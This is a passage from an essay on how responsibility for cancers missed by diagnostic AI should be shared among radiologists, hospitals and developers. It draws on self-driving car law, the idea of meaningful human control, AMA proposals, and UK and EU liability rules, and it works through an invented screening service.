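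| Training and licence | Ordinary driving licence | Years of specialist training and a medical licence |
| Who chose the system | Often the driver, never the pedestrian | The hospital or screening programme |
| Operating domain | Mostly visible, such as road type and weather | Partly hidden, such as the patient's history |
| Who can stop the system | The driver, or the company for all its cars | The radiologist for scans she reads, the hospital or company for the rest |

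A driver who stops watching the road endangers herself, but a radiologist who stops looking carefully does not. Medicine relies more on professional duty, and specialists can reasonably be held to a higher standard than the law sets for ordinary drivers. However, a licence to do a task does not show that someone can supervise a machine doing it. Drivers learn to drive and radiologists learn to read scans, but supervising a machine requires watching for rare errors, which is a different skill.

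The patient is more like the couple beside the parked Tahoe than like the driver, since she did not choose the system and cannot stop it, though unlike the couple she may benefit from it. Shujaat wants consent to cover how much autonomy the AI has, and *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that patients should know the system's purpose, risks and limits. Telling her these things respects her but does not make her responsible for the system's errors if she has no real alternative.

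It is harder in medicine than in driving to tell when a system is outside its operating domain. A car can often detect that it is raining or that the motorway is ending. Ghuwalewala and colleagues describe a COVID-19 detector, developed with data from Hong Kong hospitals, that worked very well on Chinese scans but worse on German ones. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare warned that AI products may "perform differently in different settings", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

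Shujaat's "clinical operating domain" therefore includes the type of patient, the imaging equipment, reasons not to use the system, and how long an error remains reversible. Software may not be able to check all of this. Vara's certificate excludes women with symptoms, but a mammogram does not show whether a woman has felt a lump, so someone at the clinic has to ask her.

### What carries over

Responsibility should shift to whoever has control, as Britain plans for self-driving cars. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and prevent harm.

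US law has mostly not followed. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that healthcare providers remain liable in most states when they use an AI tool. He saw a possible sign of change in the malpractice insurance obtained by Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah.

Shared supervision is the hardest arrangement to make fair in either field. The machine does most of the work and is usually right, but a person must notice when it is wrong. Vasquez failed to do this in Tempe, as did many of the readers in Taib's study. Vasquez was careless and the readers may not have been, but both were doing a task, designed by others, that people tend to do badly. The British rules address this by specifying when responsibility passes from one party to another. A hospital could do the same by either giving the radiologist time to read a scan properly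 or letting an approved AI report it, rather than asking her to sign reports she has barely checked.

A named body can also be held responsible for the machine when it is used within its approved domain. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a public register will identify the entity responsible for each authorised vehicle in Britain. A patient whose scan the AI cleared needs a named body even more than a crash victim does, because no clinician made the decision and she has no physical evidence, such as a wrecked car, to examine. If a clinic used the AI on a patient whom the clinic should have excluded, it should be responsible for that choice.

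### Where the comparison fails

A car that meets something it cannot handle must act within seconds, and even stopping may be dangerous. An imaging system can pass the scan to a radiologist, which usually causes only a short delay, so its maker has less excuse than a carmaker for letting it guess. The radiologist also has less excuse than a driver for failing to look again, as long as her hospital gives her the time. If it does not, the cause is staffing and management, which people can change. Emergencies such as a bowel obstruction are more like driving because there is less time.

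Passengers going to the same place want much the same thing, to arrive safely, but two patients with the same shadow on a scan may need different things. One may have a scar from earlier surgery, and another may be so frail that she would refuse treatment whatever a biopsy found. These differences between patients matter less for reading a screening mammogram than for deciding what to do about it, so rules borrowed from driving would suit reading scans better than choosing treatment.

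The most serious difference is the delay before a miss comes to light. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a 64-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray and the AI highlights nothing. Reassured, the radiologist reports no significant abnormality. Six months later, doctors find lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and a review of the first X-ray reveals an abnormality that should have led to further tests.

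A crash starts an investigation almost immediately, and the car's data may show what happened. The man's normal report gave nobody a reason to investigate. The AI also did not prompt the radiologist to take over, because it had not detected a problem. A carmaker can count crashes as they happen, but by the time a screening programme learns how many cancers its AI missed, it may be using a different version of the software.

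### Applying meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics worried that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but not really in control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

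The condition they call tracking requires the system, including the people operating the machine, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results by tracking the wrong thing, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

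Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

#### A supervised car

The reasons a car should track include traffic law and the safety of everyone on the road. Uber's test car did not respond properly to a pedestrian outside a marked crossing, so the car and driver together could track safety only while Vasquez was watching. Engineers can improve tracking by changing the car's surroundings as well as its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely mix with cyclists and pedestrians. Geofencing has a similar effect.

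Tracing is less straightforward. McGee knew that he was the driver, but he seems to have expected too much of Autopilot. Tesla's engineers understood its limits better, but the company maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split with weapons. Programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They call this a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use.

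Their formal condition is easier to meet, since it requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" both things, as Tesla's engineers surely were. This looser condition seems better, because otherwise a company could create a responsibility gap just by insisting that its customers are responsible.

#### An AI-assisted scan

A mammography AI should respond to signs of cancer and not, for example, to the look of images from a machine that a hospital uses mainly for sicker patients. Good accuracy at one hospital does not rule out this error, just as good results on the wolf photographs did not. The AI's threshold should also reflect how bad a miss is compared with a needless recall. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or policymakers instead of the radiologist's, so a screening programme that chose its threshold openly could have meaningful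 control over scans that no radiologist reads. If the company chose the threshold and the programme never asked about it, the system would be tracking the company's reasons.

The reasons relevant to a treatment decision include what the patient wants. The AI may have no information about this, so the arrangement meets the condition only if a clinician has time to talk to her.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* says that tracing requires, at a minimum, that clinicians using an image-analysis tool know how well it performed in validation, how it is known to fail, and which populations supplied its training data. A radiologist who has this information and knows that patients will hold her to account is a competent person to whom the result can be traced. If she lacks the information, the next people to consider are those who should have provided it.

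Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar view of pilots, who often have to defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split second. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do his duty, and its designers must not make that check unreasonably hard. A radiologist could likewise be at fault for agreeing to supervise an AI she knew nothing about, but not if her hospital or the developer withheld the information.

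Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed the literature in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* and found no robust version of the concept for health. They propose looking at how people enable, exercise and evaluate control. Evaluation deserves particular attention in screening because tracking has to be demonstrable, and a programme cannot demonstrate it without finding out which cancers its AI missed.

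### Driver-style immunity for clinicians

*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA called in November for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. Britain's planned immunity for drivers is a possible model. In medicine, the rule might be that a clinician is not responsible for a wrong result if an authorised AI issued it from a suitable scan and she was not reading the scan herself.

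Such an immunity would do little for the clinicians who most need protection. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge is someone in a position to control the vehicle who "is not controlling it". A radiologist who reads a scan with the AI's marks on it controls the report, as a Level 2 driver controls the car, so she would get no immunity. If the AI clears scans without her, she would face little liability anyway. The rule would mainly help a radiologist whose hospital has her sign AI reports in bulk, because the hospital would have to say whether she or the AI was reading the scans.

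Extending the immunity to all AI-assisted reading would go too far, because it would excuse a radiologist who had plenty of time and did not look. Medical Protection, whose members are doctors and other health professionals, does not ask for this. In its example of the man with the cough, it says both the radiologist and the AI's maker should have been liable.

The British immunity also covers only criminal offences. Doctors rarely face prosecution for a missed diagnosis, and are much more likely to face a negligence claim or a complaint to their regulator. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against England's health service, says its schemes already cover NHS care involving AI, so an NHS radiologist would not normally pay the compensation herself.

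Immunity from negligence claims would protect the clinician more, but it could leave the patient without compensation. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that if a clinician relied on AI reasonably, the negligence claim may fail and the patient may have to consider suing the developer or supplier instead. According to Medical Protection, Britain's product liability law mainly covers tangible goods and does not readily cover AI. Injured road users will not have this problem, because the insurer pays them first.

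Medicine would need several things before it could copy the drivers' immunity fairly:

1. **Authorisation to report.** 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that an authorisation must state how a self-driving feature is switched on and off, and in which locations and circumstances it may drive. Medical regulators would need to be as specific about scans and patients, and to set a limit on missed disease.
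2. **A body that answers for the reading.** It should explain errors to patients and face penalties if it hides what it knows about the AI's weaknesses.
3. **Compensation that does not wait for a finding of fault.** An insurer or public fund could pay the patient first, as insurers will for injured road users.
4. **A proper handover.** Just as a driver gets a warning period, a radiologist should have time to read a referred scan, and know why the AI referred it, before she becomes responsible for it.
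5. **Records that last.** A driver who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge. A radiologist might have to prove years later that the AI, and not she, had read the scan.
6. **A stricter rule about unsuitable patients.** The Act removes immunity from a driver who gets the system to work outside its approved conditions by deliberately interfering with the car's equipment. In a clinic, someone could send the AI an unsuitable scan through simple carelessness, and immunity should not cover that either.

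Britain has not yet settled these matters. The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's view that clinicians should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. The government will respond separately, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

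## Sharing responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and developers

Until legislators settle these matters, a hospital that wants to use diagnostic AI can agree with its staff and the developer, before the AI reads its first scan, on who will be responsible for each part of the service. The control and knowledge conditions suggest that each duty should go to someone who can affect the outcome and who knows enough to do so well, or could find out.

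### Allocating duties in advance

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the decisions that could harm a patient, from choosing the training images to following up patients years later. Include things people may not think of as decisions, such as accepting a software update.
2. For each decision, write down who can change it and who has the information to make it well.
3. Assign the duty to whoever has both. If nobody does, change the arrangement. The contract could require the developer to hand over its test results, for example, or give the hospital control of the threshold.
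4. Name a person or post for every duty, and check that they have the time, money and authority to carry it out.
5. Imagine several ways in which a patient could come to harm, and follow each one through the list. If nobody would notice the problem, or nobody would have to tell the patient, a duty is missing.

The second step needs care, because a developer could avoid a duty by not collecting the information. If it never tested its AI on women with breast implants, it would not know how often the AI misses their cancers. The hospital should therefore ask who could most easily find out, which in this case is the developer.

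### The 7,000 cleared mammograms

In the invented screening service, the AI clears 7,000 of 10,000 mammograms, including 3 from women with cancer, and radiologists read only the other 3,000. A first attempt at the list might look like this, with a clinical director in charge of the service:

| Decision | Who controls it | Who knows most | Who should have the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and labelling training images | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must also disclose where the images came from |
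| Testing the AI on local women | Service | Service has the images, developer has the expertise | Clinical director, before the AI clears anyone |
| Setting the threshold | Developer, unless the contract changes this | Developer knows the likely misses, service knows its patients and staffing | Clinical director, using figures from the developer |
| Excluding women with symptoms | Staff at the appointment | The woman, if someone asks her | The person who takes the mammogram |
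| Updating the software | Developer | Developer | Developer for giving notice, clinical director for accepting the update |
| Reading the other 3,000 mammograms | Radiologists | Radiologists | Radiologists, if the service gives them enough time |
| Tracing later cancers to cleared mammograms | Service | Cancer registry | A named audit lead |
| Telling a woman that the AI missed her cancer | Service | Audit lead | Clinical director |

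No radiologist has a duty to check the 7,000 cleared mammograms, because no radiologist sees them. The clinical director may well be a radiologist, but she has several duties towards these women because she runs the service.

The fifth step shows that this list is incomplete. Suppose the service replaces a mammography machine. Images from the new machine look slightly different, and the AI starts to clear more mammograms that show cancer. The engineer who installs the machine has no reason to think about the AI, and the developer does not know about the new machine. Nobody on the list has to check how the machine affects the AI. The service should require the clinical director to tell the developer about new equipment and to have radiologists read every mammogram from it until tests show that the AI still works.

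Tracing later cancers is the duty most likely to be assigned to no one in practice. The hospital that later treats the woman has no particular reason to look up who or what read her last mammogram. Even if every missed cancer were later identified, a diligent audit lead would struggle to recognise an update that doubled a service's expected misses per round from 3 to 6, because a service with a good AI would have six or more misses in about one round out of twelve. Ten services with the faulty update would together have about 60 misses instead of the expected 30, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. The duty to watch for such faults therefore belongs to someone who receives data from many services. A national screening body seems a better choice than the developer, which may not be keen to find them.

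The service can check updates more quickly by keeping 200 old mammograms with known cancers. The AI misses 5% of cancers, so the current version should miss about 10 of them. If a new version misses 20, the clinical director can refuse it the same day instead of finding out about the extra misses in two or three years. This check wouldn't reveal the problem with the new machine, though, because the old mammograms came from the old one.

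All of this requires records of which version of the AI cleared which mammogram. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) describes hospitals where AI tools reach patient records through a shared account that nobody can link to a person. Balonis's company, Kiteworks, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, and half said they could not produce a complete record of AI's access to data within one business day. Kiteworks sells data security, and a screening service would need to record more than access to data, but the result suggests that many organisations would struggle to reconstruct what their AI did.

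### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the health systems that use it. The framework has no legal force, but the AMA is using it to lobby for changes in the law. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and use is outside their control.

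According to Balonis, the AMA holds physicians responsible for the clinical judgement they can "meaningfully exercise", and health systems responsible for how they select, introduce, govern and monitor AI. The AMA adds that a physician's oversight cannot substitute for adequate evidence and system design. This matters most for developers, who should not release a poorly tested product and rely on doctors to catch its mistakes.

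Under the AMA's approach, the radiologists in the invented service would be responsible for their readings of the 3,000 mammograms, the service would be responsible for testing the AI and tracing its misses, and the developer would be responsible for the quality of the software and the evidence for it. The five steps produced a close match. The main difference is that they assign each duty to a particular person, whereas the AMA doesn't specify who within an organisation is responsible.

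Much depends on what "meaningfully exercise" means. A developer could say that a radiologist's judgement is meaningful because she can always reject the AI's marks when she sees them. She might reply that her judgement isn't meaningful if she has only 16 seconds for each mammogram. The test of real control described earlier would make the phrase more precise.

#### How autonomy changes the division

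If physicians answer only for their own judgement, their share of responsibility should fall as the AI decides more, with the rest passing to the health system and the developer. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them.

Under the AMA's framework, AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. In June 2026, the AMA also adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and physicians should oversee its use in patient care.

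It is hard to require physicians to oversee every use of AI while also limiting their liability for it. A physician with that duty will appear to control the AI, and patients and courts will tend to blame her when it fails. If the profession wants less liability, it may have to give up some authority over AI, at least for scans that doctors have no realistic chance of checking.

#### Contracts that pass liability on

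The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In such a clause, one party promises to reimburse the other for certain losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, it pays its own $400,000 and reimburses the developer's $600,000. The hospital then pays for the developer's mistakes, even though the developer decides how carefully to test the software.

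Such clauses can be fair. If a clinic uses the AI on women with symptoms after the developer has clearly excluded them, it seems reasonable for the clinic to cover the developer's loss. A large hospital may also accept some of the developer's risk in return for a lower price. The clauses are unfair when they make a hospital pay for faults it could not have found, particularly if it had no choice but to accept the developer's terms.

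Licence terms can also keep a developer from becoming liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over the death of a patient who had been screened with a tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts accept such terms, developers can assign responsibility to clinicians in writing without helping them detect errors.

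### The proposed shield for doctors

In 2025, the AMA told the US government that worries about liability were making doctors hesitate to adopt AI. In November 2026, it went further than its earlier requests for limits on physicians' liability and called for a legal shield for physicians who use an AI product as intended. Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use a particular product.

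Bettelheim describes two situations in which doctors could reasonably want protection. AI that sorts patients may underestimate how ill someone is without the doctor knowing. AI may also recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what information it used.

The condition that doctors use AI "as intended" may protect radiologists less than they hope. A developer can state in its instructions that a radiologist must examine the whole image herself and treat the AI's marks only as an aid. If she then misses the same cancer as the AI, the developer will say she did not follow the instructions. Legislators could avoid this by also requiring that the intended use be achievable at the speed hospitals actually work.

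Like a driver-style immunity, the shield could leave a patient with only a claim against a company, which is harder to win. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the company can pay, but the patient would still have to prove that it is liable. A patient's lawyer could fairly ask the AMA to support automatic compensation, or at least a lighter burden of proof, in exchange for the shield.

Hospitals and developers would also like responsibility to fall elsewhere. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how well their systems perform, because hospitals have trouble identifying flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed was commenting on device regulation, not the AMA's shield, but its position and the hospitals' could together leave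 much of the monitoring undone.

Some regulators have wanted to give doctors more responsibility. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA, who favoured shared liability, told Law360 that the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, had published principles that would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by how much the principles emphasised physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

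Not all academic lawyers support a shield. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, would keep treating physicians primarily liable for decisions made with assistive AI, but let them defend themselves by showing that they used it properly. This is better than a shield for a patient whose doctor was careless, because the claim can go ahead. It also protects careful doctors, but only after a lawsuit, and avoiding lawsuits is a large part of what the AMA wants.

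### How the law divides liability now

A patient whose cancer was missed can bring several kinds of claim. The most familiar is negligence, in which she must show that somebody owed her a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and so caused her harm. English courts usually apply the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case. A doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the doctor's actions, unless that opinion has no logical basis. A radiologist who relied on an AI's "normal" result could therefore mount a defence by showing that competent colleagues would have done the same.

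The standard may change as AI improves. Iong notes that if an AI tool becomes highly accurate or routine, a doctor could be negligent for not using it. That would protect patients from doctors who ignore good evidence, but it may make doctors follow the AI against their own judgement because they expect a court to compare their decisions with its output.

A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the carelessness is obvious. In *Gregg v Scott*, a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The mistake delayed his cancer treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim in 2005 because even with prompt treatment he would probably not have been cured. A patient who sues over a cancer that an AI missed faces the same problem, since she must show that finding it earlier would probably have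 made a difference.

An employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability makes sure that the patient can collect compensation, but it still requires proof that an employee was at fault. It also depends on employment, and many American radiologists belong to separate practices rather than to the hospital. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an AI without testing it or by giving radiologists too little time. For the missed cancer case, this is often the more accurate claim, because it concerns decisions the hospital controlled.

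A patient who sues the developer under product liability law generally does not have to prove carelessness as she would in a negligence claim, but she must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. Iong explains that if the system keeps learning, the developer could say the fault arose from data it processed after the sale, not from its original design. In American law, the maker of a medical product usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, so a good warning to the radiologist can defeat the patient's claim even if she never saw it.

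These rules help explain why the clinician is easier to sue than the developer, but perception also matters. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Johns Hopkins researchers found people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers suggested that because people see the clinician as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

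English law also gives a patient little reason to sue everyone who may be liable. If the hospital and the developer both contributed to the same harm, she can usually recover the full amount from the hospital, which may then claim a contribution from the developer. But if the hospital has signed away that right, the developer may pay nothing and may never have to disclose what it knew.

Developers may still be held responsible. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the US are concluding that companies bear responsibility for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. The Alabama case shows that a contract can still make it harder to hold a developer responsible.

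### The EU's new rules

A revised EU Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after that date. A substantial update can count as a new product, so lawyers may disagree about which rules apply to an AI system that a hospital bought before the deadline and updated after it.

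The patient must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but courts can order the developer to disclose evidence if her claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules address much of the disadvantage patients face when suing over opaque software.

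Some other provisions bear directly on how responsibility is shared:

- A developer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the patient. A licence like the one in Alabama would not defeat her product liability claim.
- It cannot pay her less because someone else, such as the radiologist, also contributed to the harm.
- It remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by failing to supply an update needed for safety, while the software is under its control.
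- Courts must take account of a product's ability to go on learning. This weakens the excuse that the fault arose after the sale.

Some patients whose cancer an AI misses will get no compensation under the directive. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and that does not include catching every cancer. The AI in the invented service misses 3 of 60 cancers, and the service knew roughly how many to expect. A woman with one of those cancers may have no product claim if the AI was working as well as the developer promised. Her case is much stronger if the developer hid that the AI performs worse on dense breasts, or released an update that doubled the number of missed cancers.

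National negligence law still applies to claims against hospitals and clinicians. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove how AI caused harm, but later withdrew the proposal.

#### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Most AI that counts as a medical device will be high-risk under the Act. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice problems, and override or stop them. The Act also mentions automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

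An EU amendment in force since July 2026 delayed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties will start on 2 August 2028. The original date for medical devices was August 2027.

The Act requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a radiologist need not read every scan. For the 7,000 cleared mammograms, a service might meet this requirement by testing updates, monitoring results and being able to stop the AI. Naming a radiologist as the overseer of mammograms she never opens would probably not be enough.

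The Act may help patients obtain compensation, although it does not itself provide it. Under the new directive, a court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the oversight duties apply, a developer whose design makes errors hard to notice could therefore find it harder to defend a claim. Until then, the presumption can rest on a breach of the ordinary safety rules for medical devices.

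### Other ways to pay for the AI's misses

Negligence and product liability both leave out the patient whose cancer was missed although nobody was careless and nothing was defective. Three alternatives would change who pays:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who is encouraged to take care | Who answers to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claims, as now | Usually the clinician's employer or insurer | Mainly the clinician and hospital | Clinician and hospital |
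| Developer accepts liability | Developer or its insurer | Mainly the developer | Hospital, unless the developer agrees to |
| Pooled insurance | Everyone who pays into the pool | Few people, unless contributions follow error rates | Nobody, unless the scheme names someone |
| Hospital-wide liability | Hospital or its insurer | Hospital, and the developer if the hospital can recover money from it | Hospital |

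#### Developers accepting liability

Digital Diagnostics, which sells LumineticsCore, has said for years that it accepts liability for the system's performance when clinics use it as directed. This suits a product that diagnoses by itself, because the primary care doctor cannot check the result. Doctronic's malpractice insurance is a similar step. Tanner reports that Utah was considering shared liability. But Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI described "a standoff" between many health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

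A developer that pays for misses has good reason to find out where its AI fails. It may also set a more cautious threshold and pass more mammograms to radiologists, which would reduce both its liability and the main benefit of the product. A small company may not be able to pay, so its promise to accept liability is worth little without insurance. The hospital must also remain responsible for using the AI only on suitable patients, since the developer cannot check this.

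#### Pooled insurance

A levy on each AI reading could fund a scheme to compensate patients without a lawsuit. The US vaccine injury programme is funded in a similar way, by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. Sweden compensates patients for avoidable injuries without asking whether a particular doctor was at fault, though a missed diagnosis is judged roughly by what an experienced specialist would have found. A fund for AI might instead compensate patients for any cancer that was visible on a cleared mammogram.

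Suppose the fund pays an average of £100,000 for each of the three cancers missed in the invented service. The levy would be about £43 for each of the 7,000 cleared mammograms, or £30 if the service spread it over all 10,000 women. The patients would receive money much sooner than through the courts, and nobody would have to blame a clinician first.

On the same figures, having a radiologist read all 7,000 would take about 58 hours and might catch one of the three cancers, with 140 needless recalls. At £100 an hour for her time and £200 for each recall, this would cost about £34,000, much less than the £100,000 the fund would save. Whoever pays for misses would therefore want her back. But the payer would have no reason to count the worry and extra tests of the 140 healthy women, because they would receive no compensation. The screening programme should count these harms when it sets the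 threshold, and should not leave the decision to an insurer.

Negligence law creates the opposite incentive. If nobody was careless, the payer owes the three women nothing, so checking saves it no money. Neither rule gives a payer a financial reason to balance missed cancers against needless recalls the way women themselves might want.

A flat levy also does little to reward careful developers and hospitals. An insurer could charge more for products that miss more cancers. Three misses a year are too few to judge a single service, just as they were too few for the audit lead to recognise a fault, but the insurer could compare products across many services. Contributions should therefore probably depend on the AI's national record and on whether each hospital runs its own tests.

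#### Hospital-wide liability

The hospital could instead pay for the AI's errors as if the AI were one of its employees. Iong explains that some legal scholars go further and argue that a hospital has a duty to provide safe care that it cannot delegate to a machine, however autonomous. The patient could then claim against a solvent organisation, and the hospital would have a strong reason to examine the AI before buying it and to monitor it afterwards. Iong warns that monitoring could become too expensive, or that hospitals might avoid useful AI for fear of liability.

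Holding the hospital liable is practical because the patient already knows whom to claim against. She does not first have to find out whether the AI, the new machine or an unsuitable threshold caused the missed diagnosis. But the hospital cannot correct the training data or repair a faulty update. It therefore needs a right to recover money from the developer when the product was defective or the developer withheld what it knew, and an indemnity clause should not be able to remove that right.

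A more radical proposal would make the AI itself a legal person with its own insurance. No country has adopted this, and it would not solve much, because people would still have to supply the money. As Iong points out, any penalty on the AI would also fall on its owners or on those who lose the use of it.

For any cancer missed among the 7,000 cleared mammograms, the fairest arrangement is probably for the screening service to explain the miss and pay compensation first, with an insured developer reimbursing it if a defect was responsible. A fund could cover misses that occur even when the AI works as promised. Everyone who benefits from the service has good reason to contribute to the fund, because the women harmed by these misses bear the risks of a system that saves radiologists' time and spares other women unnecessary tests.

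## Judging responsibility after a missed diagnosis

A fund or an insurer can compensate a patient without deciding whether anyone behaved badly. She will still want to know, and so will the clinician and the hospital. Whoever investigates already knows something that nobody knew at the time, which is that the patient had cancer. A fair procedure has to keep that fact from settling every other question. It could have four steps:

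1. Rebuild what the AI showed, to whom and when.
2. Establish what the clinician could have known and done at that moment.
3. Look for earlier choices that made the error likely.
4. Decide separately who deserves blame, who must answer to the patient and who should pay.

For the first step, investigators need the clinician's record of the reading. Running the current version of the AI on the old scan can't replace that record, because an update may have changed the result. Logged reading times show how long the clinician had the scan open.

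Hindsight does the most harm at the second step. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a 1993 study of women whose breast cancer had shown up on a mammogram. Reviewers who reread the women's earlier mammograms found signs of cancer in 41% of them when reading blind, but in 75% when they knew about the later findings. An investigator who compares the old scan with the new one will therefore see many cancers that a careful reader could have missed.

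Missing even a large abnormality does not prove that a clinician was careless. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it.

A better test is to mix the old scan with many others, mostly normal, and give them to radiologists who do not know why they are reading them. One group sees the AI's result as the clinician saw it, and another reads without AI. Suppose seven out of ten find the cancer unaided but only four out of ten find it when the AI reports "normal", which is close to the rates in the reader study by Taib and colleagues. Then most colleagues would have made the same mistake in the clinician's position, which is a reason not to blame her.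 The drop from seven to four is a reason to examine the hospital's decision to show her the AI's result first. Ten readers can give only a rough answer, and people may look harder than usual during a test.

Managers and developers also need protection from hindsight, and imagining that the scan had been healthy helps. The threshold, the staffing or a two-second reading deserves criticism if it would have been indefensible even then, but not merely because the patient turned out to have cancer.

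### One cancer, three misses

Suppose that a woman has a screening mammogram and receives a normal report. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, which is cancer, and the old mammogram shows a small mass in the same place. The blind test gives the results above. The error could have happened in three ways:

| | AI cleared the scan unread | Radiologist followed the AI's wrong "normal" | Radiologist overruled the AI's correct flag |
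|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have changed the report | Clinical director and developer, through earlier choices | Radiologist, and whoever set her pace and what she saw first | Mainly the radiologist |
| What would deserve blame | An untested update, a concealed weakness, or a patient the clinic should have excluded | Not looking, or a pace that made looking impossible | Dismissing the mark without a good reason |
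| Who answers to the patient | Clinical director | Radiologist and clinical director | Radiologist and clinical director |
| Who should pay | Service first, then the developer if the AI was defective | Employer if she or the hospital was careless, developer if the AI was defective | Employer if she was careless |

In all three cases, a fund could pay if nobody was at fault and nothing was defective.

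When the AI cleared the scan and no radiologist read it, no radiologist deserves blame for missing the cancer. Seven out of ten radiologists would have seen it. The service may still have been right to leave the scan unread, because radiologists find few cancers when they check such scans and recall many healthy women. The clinical director accepted that trade-off on behalf of every woman screened and now has to defend it to the woman whose cancer was missed.

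If the radiologist examined the scan properly and still followed the AI's wrong result, she made an ordinary mistake. If she had the scan open for two seconds, she was careless, but she might well have missed the cancer anyway. In that case she is more clearly to blame for how she works than for this patient's delayed diagnosis, and her other two-second readings deserve the same criticism even if all those patients were healthy. The hospital could have let her read the scan before showing her the AI's "normal" result. If it knew how much radiologists can be misled when the AI flags nothing, it should explain why it did not do this.

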